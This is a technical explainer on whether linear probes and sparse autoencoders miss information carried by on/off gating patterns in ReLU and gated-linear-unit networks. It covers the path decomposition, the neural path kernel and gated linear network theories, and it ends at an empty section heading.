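# Do sparse autoencoders and linear probes miss information carried by gating patterns?

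## Gates, magnitudes, and what probes and sparse autoencoders read

Each layer of a neural network multiplies a vector by learned weights, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the resulting vector to the next layer. These vectors are the network's activations, and researchers often study them to find out what the network has learned. Two of the most common tools for this are linear probes and sparse autoencoders (SAEs). A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some property from an activation vector. An SAE rebuilds an activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Both tools treat a piece of information as a direction in the space of activations.

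A network computes partly by switching its units on and off, and different inputs activate different sets of units. Some researchers argue that much of what a network has learned lies in which units are active rather than in how strongly they fire. If so, tools that search for directions, such as linear probes and sparse autoencoders, might miss much of it. Whether they do, and how much, depends on what counts as "on" and on which vector the tool reads.

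### Hard gates

The simplest case is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. The unit first computes a weighted sum of its inputs, z = w·x + b, which is its pre-activation. It then outputs max(z, 0): the sum itself if the sum is positive, and zero otherwise. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, write the same function as a product:

ReLU(z) = z · 1(z > 0)

The factor 1(z > 0) is the unit's gate. It equals 1 when z is positive, which lets the signal pass, and 0 otherwise. The unit's magnitude is how strongly it fires when the gate is open. The gating pattern for an input is the list of on/off states of all the gates in one or more layers.

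If three units have pre-activations of 2.0, −1.0 and 0.5, they output 2.0, 0 and 0.5, and their gating pattern is (1, 0, 1). Another input that produces pre-activations of 0.1, −7 and 30 has the same gating pattern but very different magnitudes.

Gates matter because they are the only nonlinear part of a ReLU layer. Put the gates for input x on the diagonal of a matrix D(x). A layer of ReLU units followed by an output matrix then computes

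W₂ D(x) (W₁x + b₁) + b₂

As long as D(x) stays the same, this is an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant). If a gate changes, the map changes too. Theorists have used this dependence on the gating pattern to write a whole network's output as a sum over the paths on which every gate is open.

### Soft gates and gated linear units

Few recent language models use plain ReLU units. Hendrycks and Gimpel derived a smoother function, the GELU, from a random gate that multiplies a unit's pre-activation z by 1 with probability Φ(z) and by 0 otherwise, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The GELU is the average output, z·Φ(z). The similar SiLU (or Swish) replaces Φ with the logistic sigmoid and outputs z·sigmoid(z). In both, the gate is a number between 0 and 1 that rises smoothly with z. It never reaches 0, so at z = −1 the GELU gives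 about −0.16 and the SiLU about −0.27, where a ReLU would give exactly zero.

The gated linear unit (GLU) adds a second branch. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, took a design that Dauphin and colleagues had introduced in 2016 and tried several versions of it in transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Each hidden unit computes two weighted sums of the same input, a gate branch g and an up branch u, and multiplies them after passing the gate branch through a nonlinear function σ:

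a = σ(g) · u

This is called SwiGLU when σ = SiLU and GeGLU when σ = GELU. PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen adopted SwiGLU, according to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026). Google's Gemma models use GeGLU.

The word "gate" fits this unit loosely. SiLU(g) is the product g·sigmoid(g), and only the sigmoid stays between 0 and 1. For large positive g, SiLU(g) keeps growing, so the gate branch contributes to the magnitude as well as to the switching. The up branch, u, can have either sign. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) notes that when g is strongly positive, the unit adds its output weight vector to the model's running state if u is positive and subtracts it if u is negative. Gerstner and Schütze also warn against treating SiLU as a ReLU in practice, because they found neurons whose weakly negative gate values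 visibly mattered.

Researchers can get an on/off pattern from such units in at least three ways. They can use the sign of g, use the sign of a, or count only the few units with the largest activations as on. The table applies all three methods to five invented SwiGLU units, and the third method counts the top three as on.

| Unit | g | u | a = SiLU(g)·u | Sign of g | Sign of a | Among the three largest in size |
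|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 5.72 | on | + | yes |
| B | 3 | −2 | −5.72 | on | − | yes |
| C | 3 | 0.05 | 0.14 | on | + | no |
| D | −1 | 2 | −0.54 | off | − | yes |
| E | −5 | −2 | 0.07 | off | + | no |

In units C and D, the gate value doesn't match the size of the output. Unit C has an open gate but almost no output, because its up branch is near zero. Unit D has a negative gate value but still outputs more than C.

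Each definition has a drawback. The sign of g is the closest match to a ReLU gate, but it doesn't show whether the unit had any effect. The sign of a depends on both branches and is partly a matter of convention. Gerstner and Schütze note that flipping the signs of a unit's up weights and output weights together leaves its behaviour unchanged but flips the sign of a on every input. A top-k cut keeps the units that contribute most, but it makes each unit's state depend on the other units, since a unit can drop out of the top k without any change in its own activation. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) combines two of these definitions. It splits each neuron into two features according to the sign of a, then counts the k largest resulting values in the layer as "on", with k at about 50. The paper ties this scheme to the geometry of the neurons' weights.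 A top-k pattern of this kind depends partly on magnitudes, so a finding about it may not hold for the signs of g.

### Where the units sit in a transformer

A transformer keeps one running vector for each token of text, the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its result back. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write one layer as two additions:

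h′ = h + Attn(h)
h_new = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attention moves information between token positions. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which contains the ReLU or GLU units, works on each position separately. In a GLU model, the MLP takes a normalised copy x of the residual stream, computes g = W_gate x and u = W_up x, multiplies the two branches to get the hidden activations a, and returns W_down a. The hidden layer is typically much wider than the residual stream.

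This gives three vectors to examine around each MLP: the residual stream, the hidden layer and the MLP output. In the hidden layer, the nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately, so the individual units are meaningful axes. Barez and colleagues call this a privileged basis. The residual stream has no such basis, so a feature there may lie along any direction.

Most of the available tools read vectors such as the residual stream, not the individual hidden units of the MLP. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) presents a large public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, trained on each layer's attention head outputs, MLP output and residual stream after the MLP. None of these SAEs was trained on the MLP hidden layer, where the gating happens, though some earlier SAEs were trained on MLP activations. Probes can be fitted to any activations, but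 much of the work on language models fits them to the residual stream.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The case for looking at directions rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks represent features as directions in activation space. A feature here means some property or concept that the network keeps track of, such as the sentiment of a sentence. In the formulation of Barez and colleagues, an activation vector is approximately a weighted sum,

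h(x) ≈ Σᵢ αᵢ(x) φᵢ

where φᵢ is the fixed direction for feature i and αᵢ(x) is its strength on input x. Such a sum may hold more features than the vector has dimensions, provided that only a few are active at once. Researchers call this superposition.

In *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), Lewis Smith of Google DeepMind distinguishes two versions of the feature hypothesis. The weak form holds that some or many of the features a network uses are directions, and the strong form holds that all or the vast majority are. Smith considers the weak form well supported and the strong form speculative, and notes that finding many linear features does little to show that there are no nonlinear ones. He also raises the possibility, directly relevant to gating, that a network may contain tacit knowledge in how its circuits respond, without any vector representing it. For example,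 a chess program could move knights correctly without explicitly representing the rule.

In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) list several counterexamples to the strong form, including language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle and small recurrent networks that encode a token's position in concentric layers. They find the weak form harder to deal with because almost no result could refute it. They propose tying every claim to a particular model, location, feature definition and dataset.

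A linear probe's accuracy can depend heavily on how the feature is defined. Nanda and colleagues probed a network trained on sequences of moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to distinguish white pieces from black ones reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, which looked like evidence of a nonlinear representation. When the researchers trained probes to distinguish the current player's pieces from the opponent's, accuracy rose to 99%. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks linear structure, because the researchers may have chosen the wrong labels.

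### How a linear probe works

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the linear classifier probe to follow what happens between a network's input and its output. In the paper's image networks, the classes became steadily easier to separate with a linear classifier at deeper layers. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the general procedure. A researcher runs a trained model on a set of inputs, records the activation vector h at a chosen layer, and labels each input with a property of interest, such as whether a word is a noun. The researcher then trains a second model to predict the label from h. If the second model predicts well on new inputs, h contains information about the property.

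For a yes/no property, a linear probe computes

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

and predicts "yes" when p exceeds one half. Training adjusts only w and b and leaves the original network untouched. Geometrically, the probe places a flat boundary in activation space, with w pointing toward the "yes" side.

Linear probes are deliberately restricted to flat boundaries. A more powerful probe, such as a small neural network, will often score higher, but this may be because the property is present in a complicated form or because the probe computed it from other things in the vector. Barez and colleagues therefore advise caution when a linear probe fails and a nonlinear one succeeds. This makes it hard to look for information in gating patterns, because the tools that could recover a complicated function of the gates are also the hardest to interpret when they succeed.

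### How a sparse autoencoder works

A probe needs labels, so it can only find properties that somebody thought to ask about. An SAE needs none. It has two parts. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a much longer vector f, most of whose entries are zero:

f = s(W_enc x + b_enc)

Here s is an activation function that produces the zeros. The decoder adds up the dictionary directions that the nonzero entries select:

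x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is one direction in the dictionary. Lieberum and colleagues call these directions latents, to distinguish them from whatever features the model really has. The dictionaries in Gemma Scope range from about 16,000 to about a million latents, and the researchers trained each on 4 to 16 billion tokens of text.

Training minimises a loss with two terms:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

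The first term measures how far the reconstruction falls from the original vector. The second counts the active latents, and λ weights that count. The count gives no useful gradient, so early SAEs penalised the sum of the latents' activations instead. This penalty pushes activations down even when a feature is clearly present, an effect known as shrinkage. It also requires limiting the length of the decoder's columns, or the SAE could lower the penalty by making every activation small and every column long.

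The reconstruction error, x − x̂, is the part of x that the dictionary fails to rebuild. Researchers usually report its size as the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that this error has structure of its own.

The first term of the SAE loss is a squared distance, so it does not specifically penalize losing gate information. Suppose a ReLU unit's pre-activation moves from −0.01 to 0.01. Its gate flips, but the vector that feeds the unit may hardly change, and an SAE trained on that vector could confuse the two cases with almost no increase in its loss. The flip also has little effect on the unit's current output, because a ReLU is continuous at zero, but it changes how the layer responds to further changes in the input.

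### The dictionary's own gates

SAEs also contain switches, which are easy to confuse with the model's. In a top-k SAE, the activation function keeps the k largest entries of f and sets the rest to zero. In a JumpReLU SAE, the type used in Gemma Scope, each latent has its own learned threshold θ. Activations above the threshold pass through unchanged, and those below it become zero. Gated SAEs compute separately whether a latent is active and how strongly. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) showed that, after training, a gated SAE is equivalent to a JumpReLU SAE.

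All of these gates belong to the dictionary. When a JumpReLU SAE reads the vector x entering a ReLU layer, latent j of the SAE is active if eⱼ·x + cⱼ > θⱼ, and unit i of the layer is on if wᵢ·x + bᵢ > 0. The two conditions have the same form, but training chooses eⱼ, cⱼ and θⱼ to reconstruct x from few latents, and the loss doesn't include the model's weights wᵢ. A latent therefore may or may not track one of the model's units. This is also true of a "gated SAE", whose name describes only the dictionary's design.

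### Three ways to miss something

The claim that probes and SAEs "miss" information in gating patterns can mean three different things:

1. The information is absent from the vector examined.
2. The information is present in the vector, but no linear readout or single latent exposes it.
3. The information is readable, but the method does not show how the model uses it.

Whether sense (1) applies depends only on which vector the probe or autoencoder reads. A layer computes its gates and magnitudes from the same input x, so x contains all the information in that layer's gates. For a single ReLU unit, a linear classifier on x with the unit's own weights w and bias b reproduces the gate exactly.

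There is no such guarantee for other vectors. In a ReLU hidden layer, the gates can still be read directly, since a unit is on when its activation is above zero. In a GLU hidden layer, an activation of 0.07 could come from g = −5 and u = −2, as in unit E above, or from g = 3 and u = 0.023, so the activation alone does not determine the sign of g. The MLP output mixes the units further: if two units had identical output weights, nobody could tell from the output which of them had fired. A single residual stream vector may also miss gating patterns that span several layers. Attention adds information from other tokens between one MLP and the next, so the stream at one position early in the model does not determine the gates of later layers, and the stream late in the model need not preserve information about earlier gates.

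Sense (2) concerns form. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, split the linear representation hypothesis into two claims that people often treat as one. Linear representation means that the activation vector is a weighted sum of feature directions. Linear accessibility means that a linear probe can recover each feature's value from that sum. If at most k of m possible features are active at once, a nonlinear decoder can recover them all from a number of dimensions proportional to k·log(m/k). With a linear decoder, the number of dimensions needed grows almost with the square of k. A vector can therefore store more features linearly than linear probes can read. Garg and colleagues also prove that adding a bias and an activation function to the probe does not change this result much, and an SAE's encoder usually has exactly that form.

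An SAE can fall short in this sense even when a set of probes would succeed. If a model places the days of the week on a circle, two directions describe the circle completely, but both are needed to identify the day. An SAE might spread the circle over several latents, and someone who inspected them one by one could miss it.

In sense (3), the method finds the information and the explanation stops there. Barez and colleagues stress that a successful probe shows that a property is present, and that it takes an intervention to show that the model relies on it. One such test, amnesic probing, removes the component of h that lies along the probe's direction w,

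h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

and checks whether the model's behaviour suffers. A drop in performance suggests that the model was using the information. No drop proves little, because the model may hold a second copy elsewhere.

*Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that learn one task after another, and distinguishes how readable a feature is in a layer from how well later layers read it. New training can rotate a feature to a different direction while later layers still read along the old one. Performance then drops even though the feature is as readable as before, so a newly trained probe would not detect the problem.

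SAEs have a similar limit. An SAE fitted to the residual stream represents the activations at one point in the model, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes such dictionaries as partly missing what an MLP layer does with its input. The usual response is to train a transcoder, which has the same encoder-decoder structure as an SAE but a different target. The *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* defines a transcoder as taking the normalised residual stream just before the MLP and learning to predict the MLP's output. It must therefore imitate the computation that the gates take part in. But its latents switch on and off by their own rules, so accurate predictions don't prove that the transcoder has found the layer's gates.

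## Theory: a network's output as a sum over active paths

A ReLU unit outputs its pre-activation times a gate of 1 or 0. Substituting this product into every layer turns the network's output into a sum with one term for each path from an input coordinate to the output, and a term is zero if any gate on its path is 0. This formula is exact, but it is not enough to support the claim some researchers draw from it, that a trained network stores nearly everything it has learned in its gates.

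### The path decomposition

Take a network with one hidden layer, no biases and a single output y. Hidden unit i has input weights Wᵢⱼ, gate Gᵢ(x) and output weight uᵢ. Then

y = Σᵢ uᵢ Gᵢ(x) (Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ xⱼ) = Σᵢ Σⱼ xⱼ · Gᵢ(x) · Wᵢⱼ uᵢ

Each term on the right belongs to one path from input coordinate j through hidden unit i to the output. In a deeper network, xⱼ is the output of an earlier unit, so it is also a gate times a weighted sum. Substituting this expression layer by layer leaves only input coordinates, gates and weights.

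Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2020), in *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel*, give names to the parts. For a path p in a network with d layers of weights, and so d − 1 hidden layers, they define:

- the activity A(x, p), which is the product of the d − 1 gates on the path. It equals 1 if all of them are on and 0 otherwise.
- the neural path feature φ(x, p), which is the input coordinate where the path starts, multiplied by the activity.
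- the neural path value v(p), which is the product of the d weights along the path.

The output is the inner product of the last two:

y(x) = Σₚ φ(x, p) v(p) = ⟨φ(x), v⟩

The path features change from one input to the next, but the path values depend only on the weights.

These vectors are far too long to write down for a realistic network. A network with d_in input coordinates and w units in each hidden layer has d_in · w^(d−1) paths. For example, a network with 784-pixel images as input and four hidden layers of 100 units has 108,500 weights and about 78 billion paths. The decomposition is therefore used to analyze networks, not to run them.

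Before these names existed, *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks* (2014) wrote a ReLU network's output as a sum over paths, each with a 0/1 indicator of whether it was active, to compare the network's loss with the energy of a spin glass, a disordered magnetic system. Lakshminarayanan and Singh later collected the inputs and gates into one vector and the weights into another, which let them study the gates separately.

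The decomposition also covers networks with biases and more general architectures. *Half-Space Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Lorik, Ramaswamy and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) includes biases by adding a unit to each layer that always outputs 1. *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* (2023) gives an equivalent formula for any ReLU network without loops, including those with identity and max-pooling units. *Intrinsic training dynamics of deep neural networks* (2025) uses the same general model, with skip connections, to study how such networks train.

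The sum over active paths fits current language models less well. In a SwiGLU layer, the algebra still works if SiLU(g) replaces the gate and the paths run through the up branch, but a path's activity then includes magnitudes as well as on/off states. Attention and normalisation also multiply the signal by factors that depend on the input.

### A worked example

An example network has two inputs, two hidden units and one output. Hidden unit 1 has weights (1, −1), hidden unit 2 has weights (−1, 1), and the output weights are 3 and 5.

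For the input x = (2, 1), the pre-activations are 2 − 1 = 1 and −2 + 1 = −1. Unit 1 is on and unit 2 is off, so the output is 3 × 1 = 3. For x′ = (1, 2), the pre-activations are −1 and 1. Now only unit 2 is on, and the output is 5 × 1 = 5. The network has four paths:

| Path | Feature for x = (2, 1) | Feature for x′ = (1, 2) | Path value |
|---|---|---|---|
| first input → unit 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 × 3 = 3 |
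| second input → unit 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 × 3 = −3 |
| first input → unit 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 × 5 = −5 |
| second input → unit 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 × 5 = 5 |

Multiplying each feature by its value and adding the products gives 2·3 + 1·(−3) = 3 for x and 1·(−5) + 2·5 = 5 for x′, the same outputs as before. No path is active for both inputs.

### The neural path kernel

A kernel is a function that scores how similar two inputs are. The neural path kernel is the inner product of their path features:

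H(x, x′) = ⟨φ(x), φ(x′)⟩ = Σₚ x_s(p) · x′_s(p) · A(x, p) · A(x′, p)

Here s(p) is the input coordinate where path p starts. A term is nonzero only if the path is active for both inputs. In a fully connected network, the same number of shared active paths starts at every input coordinate, because a path can change its starting point without changing any of its gates. Let Λ(x, x′) be that number. The kernel then splits into two factors:

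H(x, x′) = ⟨x, x′⟩ · Λ(x, x′)

The Gram matrix of a dataset contains the inner product of every pair of inputs. Multiplying each entry by the number of active paths the two inputs share gives the path kernel.

In the worked example, the inner product of x and x′ is 2·1 + 1·2 = 4, but the two inputs share no active paths, so Λ(x, x′) is 0 and the kernel is 0. The input (3, 1) turns on the same unit as x. Its inner product with x is 7, and the two inputs share one active path from each input coordinate, so the kernel is 7.

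With more hidden layers, the count is a product over layers:

Λ(x, x′) = τ₁ · τ₂ · … · τ_(d−1)

where τₗ is the number of units in layer l that are on for both inputs. If two inputs share no open gate in just one layer, the kernel is zero, however many they share elsewhere. Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2021), in *Disentangling deep neural networks with rectified linear units using duality*, contrast this with what happens if one simply lists all the gates as a vector of zeros and ones. The inner product of two such lists adds up the τₗ instead of multiplying them.

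Because a path is active only when every unit on it is on, two inputs typically share a smaller fraction of their active paths in a deeper network. *Rapid training of deep neural networks without skip connections or normalization layers* (2021) describes earlier work on paths by Balduzzi and colleagues, who assumed that half of the units in each layer are on for a typical input and that a quarter are on for both members of a typical pair. In a network with four hidden layers of 100 units, each input coordinate would then start 50⁴ = 6.25 million active paths for one input. About 390,000 of these (25⁴), or one in 16, would also be active for a second input. With ten hidden layers, the fraction would be one in 1,024.

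In the earlier paper *Deep Gated Networks*, Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2020) used this shrinking overlap to explain why extra depth helps training up to a point, since it makes inputs that look alike at first easier to tell apart. They argue that too much depth hurts because, at a fixed width, the kernel of a randomly initialised network also strays further from its average value as layers are added.

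### The fixed-gate theorem

The path kernel matters for learning because of its link to another kernel. The neural tangent kernel compares two inputs by the gradients of the network's output with respect to its weights:

K(x, x′) = ⟨∇y(x), ∇y(x′)⟩

If K(x, x′) is large, a small training step on x also changes the output for x′. With a squared-error loss and very small steps, the vector of training errors e follows de/dt = −K e, so K determines how fast the errors shrink. In extremely wide networks with suitable random initial weights, K barely changes during training, so the network behaves like a kernel method, which predicts the output for a new input from its similarity to the training examples.

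Lakshminarayanan and Singh ask what K becomes when the gates do not change. They use two networks of the same shape. One supplies the gates, and the other applies those gates as external switches and learns only its own weights. Their theorem makes four assumptions about a fully connected network of this kind:

- The gates for each input stay fixed during training.
- The initial weights of the learning network are statistically independent of the weights that produced the gates.
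- Each initial weight is +σ or −σ with equal probability, independently of the others, where σ shrinks in proportion to 1/√w.
- The width w goes to infinity.

Under these conditions, the tangent kernel at the start of training converges to a constant times the path kernel:

K(x, x′) → d · σ^(2(d−1)) · H(x, x′)

In the proof, the gates are fixed, so the gradient of the output is the sum of the gradients of the path values, each multiplied by its path feature. The tangent kernel is therefore a sum over pairs of paths. Two different paths that pass through the same weight must use different weights in at least one other layer. Those weights are independent and average to zero, so the pair contributes nothing on average. A path paired with itself contributes d terms, one for each of its weights, and each term is the square of the product of the other d − 1 weights, or σ^(2(d−1)). The average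 tangent kernel is therefore the path kernel times the constant. Lakshminarayanan and Singh then show that the variance around this average falls in proportion to 1/w.

So in this setting, the gates affect learning only through the number of active paths that each pair of inputs shares. In the worked example, x and x′ share none. With the gates held fixed, the output for x depends only on the weights into and out of unit 1, and the output for x′ depends only on those into and out of unit 2, so training on x doesn't change the prediction for x′.

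The theorem can also be applied to a finite network's gates. Lakshminarayanan and Singh copy each gate m times, apply the copies to a learning network that is m times wider, and rescale the initial weights by 1/√m. As m grows, the tangent kernel converges to the same constant times the path kernel of the original, finite set of gates. This gives a way to study how well a wide network would learn from the gates of a particular trained model.

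The 2021 paper extends the result to other architectures. For a network with b skip connections around fully connected blocks, the limiting kernel is a weighted sum of 2ᵇ path kernels, one for each way of including or leaving out the blocks. The paper also considers a learning network that receives a constant 1 in place of every input coordinate, so the input affects the output only through the gates. The path features are then the activities, and the factor ⟨x, x′⟩ in the kernel becomes the constant d_in.

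An ordinary ReLU network does not satisfy the theorem's assumptions. The same weights determine both whether a unit is on and what it contributes, so gates and weights are not independent. If a unit with positive inputs is on, for example, its incoming weights cannot all be negative. Lakshminarayanan and Singh acknowledge this mismatch at initialisation, but argue that fixing the gates is a mild assumption at infinite width, where activations change only by order 1/√w during training. They also found that networks with fixed random gates performed about equally well whether or not the initial weights were independent of the gates.

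This defence is limited because real networks are finite and their gates change. Lakshminarayanan and Singh themselves attribute the advantage of finite convolutional networks over infinite-width kernels to the learning of path features, which does not happen in the infinite-width limit. The theorem therefore describes how weights are learned once the gates are given, but not how training finds good gates.

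There may still be stretches of ordinary training in which no gate flips. *Deciphering Two Training Clocks in Grokking via Deep Linear Network Theory* (2026), a study of networks that generalise long after they have memorised their training data, gives a sufficient condition for this. If every pre-activation on the training set is at least ρ away from zero at some moment, then every gate keeps its state as long as no pre-activation moves by ρ or more from its value at that moment. During that time, the network acts on the training examples as a linear network made of the active units. In the worked example ρ is 1, since all four pre-activations are 1 or −1. Using the condition requires knowing beforehand how far training will move the pre-activations, so the paper treats it as a conditional bridge between nonlinear and linear training.

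### Other gated linear theories

Several other theories describe networks that are linear once the gates are known. The theories differ in what sets the gates, which affects where the learned information is stored.

In a gated linear network, training never changes the gates. *Online Learning with Gated Linear Networks* (2017) introduced the design, and Veness, Lattimore and colleagues developed it into a general learning method in *Gated Linear Networks* (2019). The design is largely unrelated to the gated linear units in language models. Each neuron converts the previous layer's probabilities into log-odds, takes a weighted sum and converts the result back into a probability that the answer is 1.

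The gating lies in the choice of weights. Each neuron has several weight vectors, and a few flat boundaries through the input space determine which one it uses. With four boundaries, an input can fall in up to 16 regions, each with its own weight vector. Veness and colleagues draw the boundaries at random before training and leave them alone. Because the conversions to and from log-odds cancel between layers, the whole network computes

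y = sigmoid(W_L(x) ··· W₂(x) W₁(x) · log-odds(p₀))

where p₀ is the vector of initial predictions and each matrix depends on the region the input falls in. For a given set of regions, this is a linear map inside a single sigmoid.

Each neuron learns on its own to predict the final answer, so the method needs no backpropagation. Veness and colleagues give up learned feature representations in return for fast learning. A large enough network can still approximate the true probabilities as closely as desired. Its gates record only roughly where an input lies, and inputs in similar directions tend to get similar codes. Everything the network learns from the data is stored in the weights.

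The deep linearly gated network, which Lakshminarayanan and Singh proposed in 2021, also uses flat boundaries in the input space but learns where to put them. A separate network with no nonlinearities computes its gates, so each gate is on in one half-space of the input. A path is active where the half-spaces of all its gates overlap, which is always a single convex region. Lorik and colleagues point out that in ordinary ReLU networks a path can be active in separate regions, because a gate in the second hidden layer depends on the outputs of ReLU units, which are piecewise linear functions of the input. In one of their examples, a path is active for inputs between 0.5 and 1.5 and between 2.5 and 3.5, but not between 1.5 and 2.5.

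Lorik and colleagues prefer to study the regions where a given path is active rather than the regions that share one full gating pattern, partly because the path regions are fewer. A network with four hidden layers of 16 units has 65,536 paths through the hidden units but up to 2⁶⁴ gating patterns. Polytope studies work with the full patterns.

#### The neural race

Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022), in *The Neural Race Reduction*, study gated deep linear networks, in which the researcher chooses the gates. The network is a graph whose nodes are layers of neurons and whose edges are weight matrices. For each input, the dataset specifies which nodes and edges are on, and signals pass linearly through those that are on.

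This makes the training equations much simpler. The gates enter them only through correlations between inputs and target outputs, which Saxe and colleagues compute separately for each pathway using the examples on which it is active. Each pathway thus learns like a linear network with its own dataset. No linear network can compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, but a gated network with four pathways, each on for one of the four possible input pairs, can. Its predicted training curve closely follows that of a 128-unit ReLU network started from small weights.

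The name "neural race" comes from a routing task in which a network receives inputs in one of M domains and must produce outputs in one of M domains, which makes M² combinations. The network could use a separate pathway for each combination or share its middle layers across combinations. A weight matrix receives a gradient contribution from every active pathway that runs through it, so shared matrices learn faster. With ten input and ten output domains, a fully shared middle matrix is trained on all 100 combinations, while a dedicated one is trained on only one. The shared pathways reduce the error first, so little error remains to train the dedicated ones.

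Sharing also helps the network handle combinations it never saw in training. In simulations with ten domains, this worked reliably once training included about 40% of the combinations. Saxe and colleagues found a similar threshold on MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 images, using rotations as input domains and permutations as output domains. The effect required small initial weights. With large initial weights, the network still learned the training combinations but kept its random internal representations and failed on new ones.

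Saxe and colleagues argue that in these networks, the gates represent where a signal should go and the neural activity represents what the input was. In the shared solution, the first hidden layer's activity is the same for a given item whichever domain it came from, so a probe on that activity could identify the item but not the domain.

#### Matching ReLU networks to gated ones

Saxe and colleagues choose the gates by hand, so their work leaves open which gates a ReLU network would learn. *Make Haste Slowly* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2025) looks for gated deep linear networks that produce the same outputs as a ReLU network throughout training. One always exists, since a researcher can copy the ReLU network's own gates. But this copy is as hard to understand as the original, so the paper looks for a match with as few distinct pathways as possible.

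Their first test is a version of XOR with a third input coordinate that separates the two classes by a margin of 2Δ. A gated network can either use this coordinate, with two pathways, or solve XOR directly, with four. The ReLU network behaved like whichever of these two gated networks learned faster. According to the theory, the two learn equally fast when Δ = √(2/3), or about 0.82. Below that value, the ReLU network learned a nonlinear boundary even though a linear one would have worked.

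In the main task, the network receives an object and one of three contexts. It must output some properties that the object has in every context and others that apply only in the current one. Jarvis and colleagues found no units in the ReLU network that were dedicated to a single context. The matching gated network had one pathway that was always on and three others that were each on in two of the three contexts. The pathways partly overshoot the correct output and compensate for one another. Jarvis and colleagues call this structured mixed selectivity because each unit responds to several contexts in an orderly way.

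For one hidden layer, they prove that no other gating scheme gives the same training curve, apart from trivial changes such as reordering the units. The proof narrows the alternatives to two schemes, which they then simulate. The scheme with overlapping contexts learned faster than the scheme with one pathway per context, and it matched the ReLU network. With four and five contexts, each context pathway was on in all but one context.

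Someone inspecting gates one at a time for a unit that fires only in context 1 would find none. The context is still easy to read from the gates, because one group of units is off in context 1 and on in the other two.

The match is looser with two hidden layers. All units in the first layer stayed on for every example, so that layer was effectively linear, and the second layer did the gating with much the same overlapping arrangement. Across 100 runs of each network, the loss no longer fell at the same time in every run. The theory assumes that the weights line up promptly with the main patterns in the data, and here they did not. The most typical runs of the two networks still agreed closely. However, the uniqueness proof relies on limits to what a single hidden layer can do with its gates, and adding a second layer removes those limits.

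Jarvis and colleagues also warn that the approach is useful only when a few pathways are enough and somebody can identify them. They offer a simple clustering method that recovers the right groups in the three-context task. Their tasks are small and highly structured, and a large network trained on natural data might need too many pathways for the reduction to explain anything.

### Why linearity does not place the features in the gates

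In the path formula, a network's output is linear in its path features, and the gates determine which path features are nonzero. One might quickly infer that the features the network has learned must be in the gates.

The most basic problem is that the formula holds for every ReLU network, whatever its weights. An untrained network's output is also linear in its path features, even though its gates are random. The network in the worked example was not trained either. Because the formula applies equally before and after training, we cannot use it to tell what training changed, or where.

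Linearity is also easy to achieve, since any function f is linear in a feature vector whose only entry is f(x). Saying that an output is linear in some features is informative when the features are simple and their weights can be chosen freely. Path features are complicated functions of the input, and the path values that weight them cannot be chosen freely. In the image network described above, 108,500 weights determine all 78 billion path values, and changing one weight in an early layer can also change the path features by flipping later gates. Fitting a linear probe is very different because the activation vector is fixed and each probe weight can be chosen freely.

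Path features depend on input values as well as gates, because each active path carries the value of an input coordinate. Doubling x in the worked example to (4, 2) leaves both gates unchanged but doubles the path features, and the output rises from 3 to 6. The input (10, 1) also has the same gates and gives 27. Lakshminarayanan and Singh use this scaling property to construct a dataset of two examples that no ReLU network without biases can fit: x with the label 1 and 2x with the label −1. The gates are identical for both, so the output for 2x is twice the output for x and must have the same sign.

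Replacing the learning network's input with a constant 1 removes this objection, because the path features then contain only gates. But the resulting network needs its own weights. With the weights of the worked example, it would output 3 − 3 = 0 for x and −5 + 5 = 0 for x′, and so fail to distinguish them. In image classification experiments, Lakshminarayanan and Singh found that newly trained weights can largely make up for the missing input values.

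A gated linear network has random gates and learns only through its weights. In the routing networks of Saxe and colleagues, the gates encode the route and the activity encodes the content. Both are linear once the gates are known, as is a ReLU network, so this linearity alone cannot show whether the gates or the weights hold what a network has learned.

Better evidence comes from tracking how path features change during training. Lorik and colleagues trained a small ReLU network on points around a circle, with a target that varied quickly on one half and slowly on the other. After training, many more paths were active on the slow half than on the fast half. A deep linearly gated network developed the same imbalance, while a version with fixed random gates took more than 2,000 training steps to reach a low error, far more than the other two networks needed. The gates had adapted to the task,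 at least in this two-dimensional case.

Lakshminarayanan and Singh make a much stronger claim about trained networks, that "almost all useful information is stored in the gates". They base it on experiments in which a second network receives a trained network's gates and learns new weights. The theorem alone would not support it. *The Sign Code* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It describes earlier work on separating gates from weights as using the gates as a device for analysis. It also aims to show that the on/off pattern contains enough information, that it dominates the network's behaviour when researchers intervene on it, and that its geometry is linked to generalisation.

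## Theory: which functions of the gates a linear method can recover
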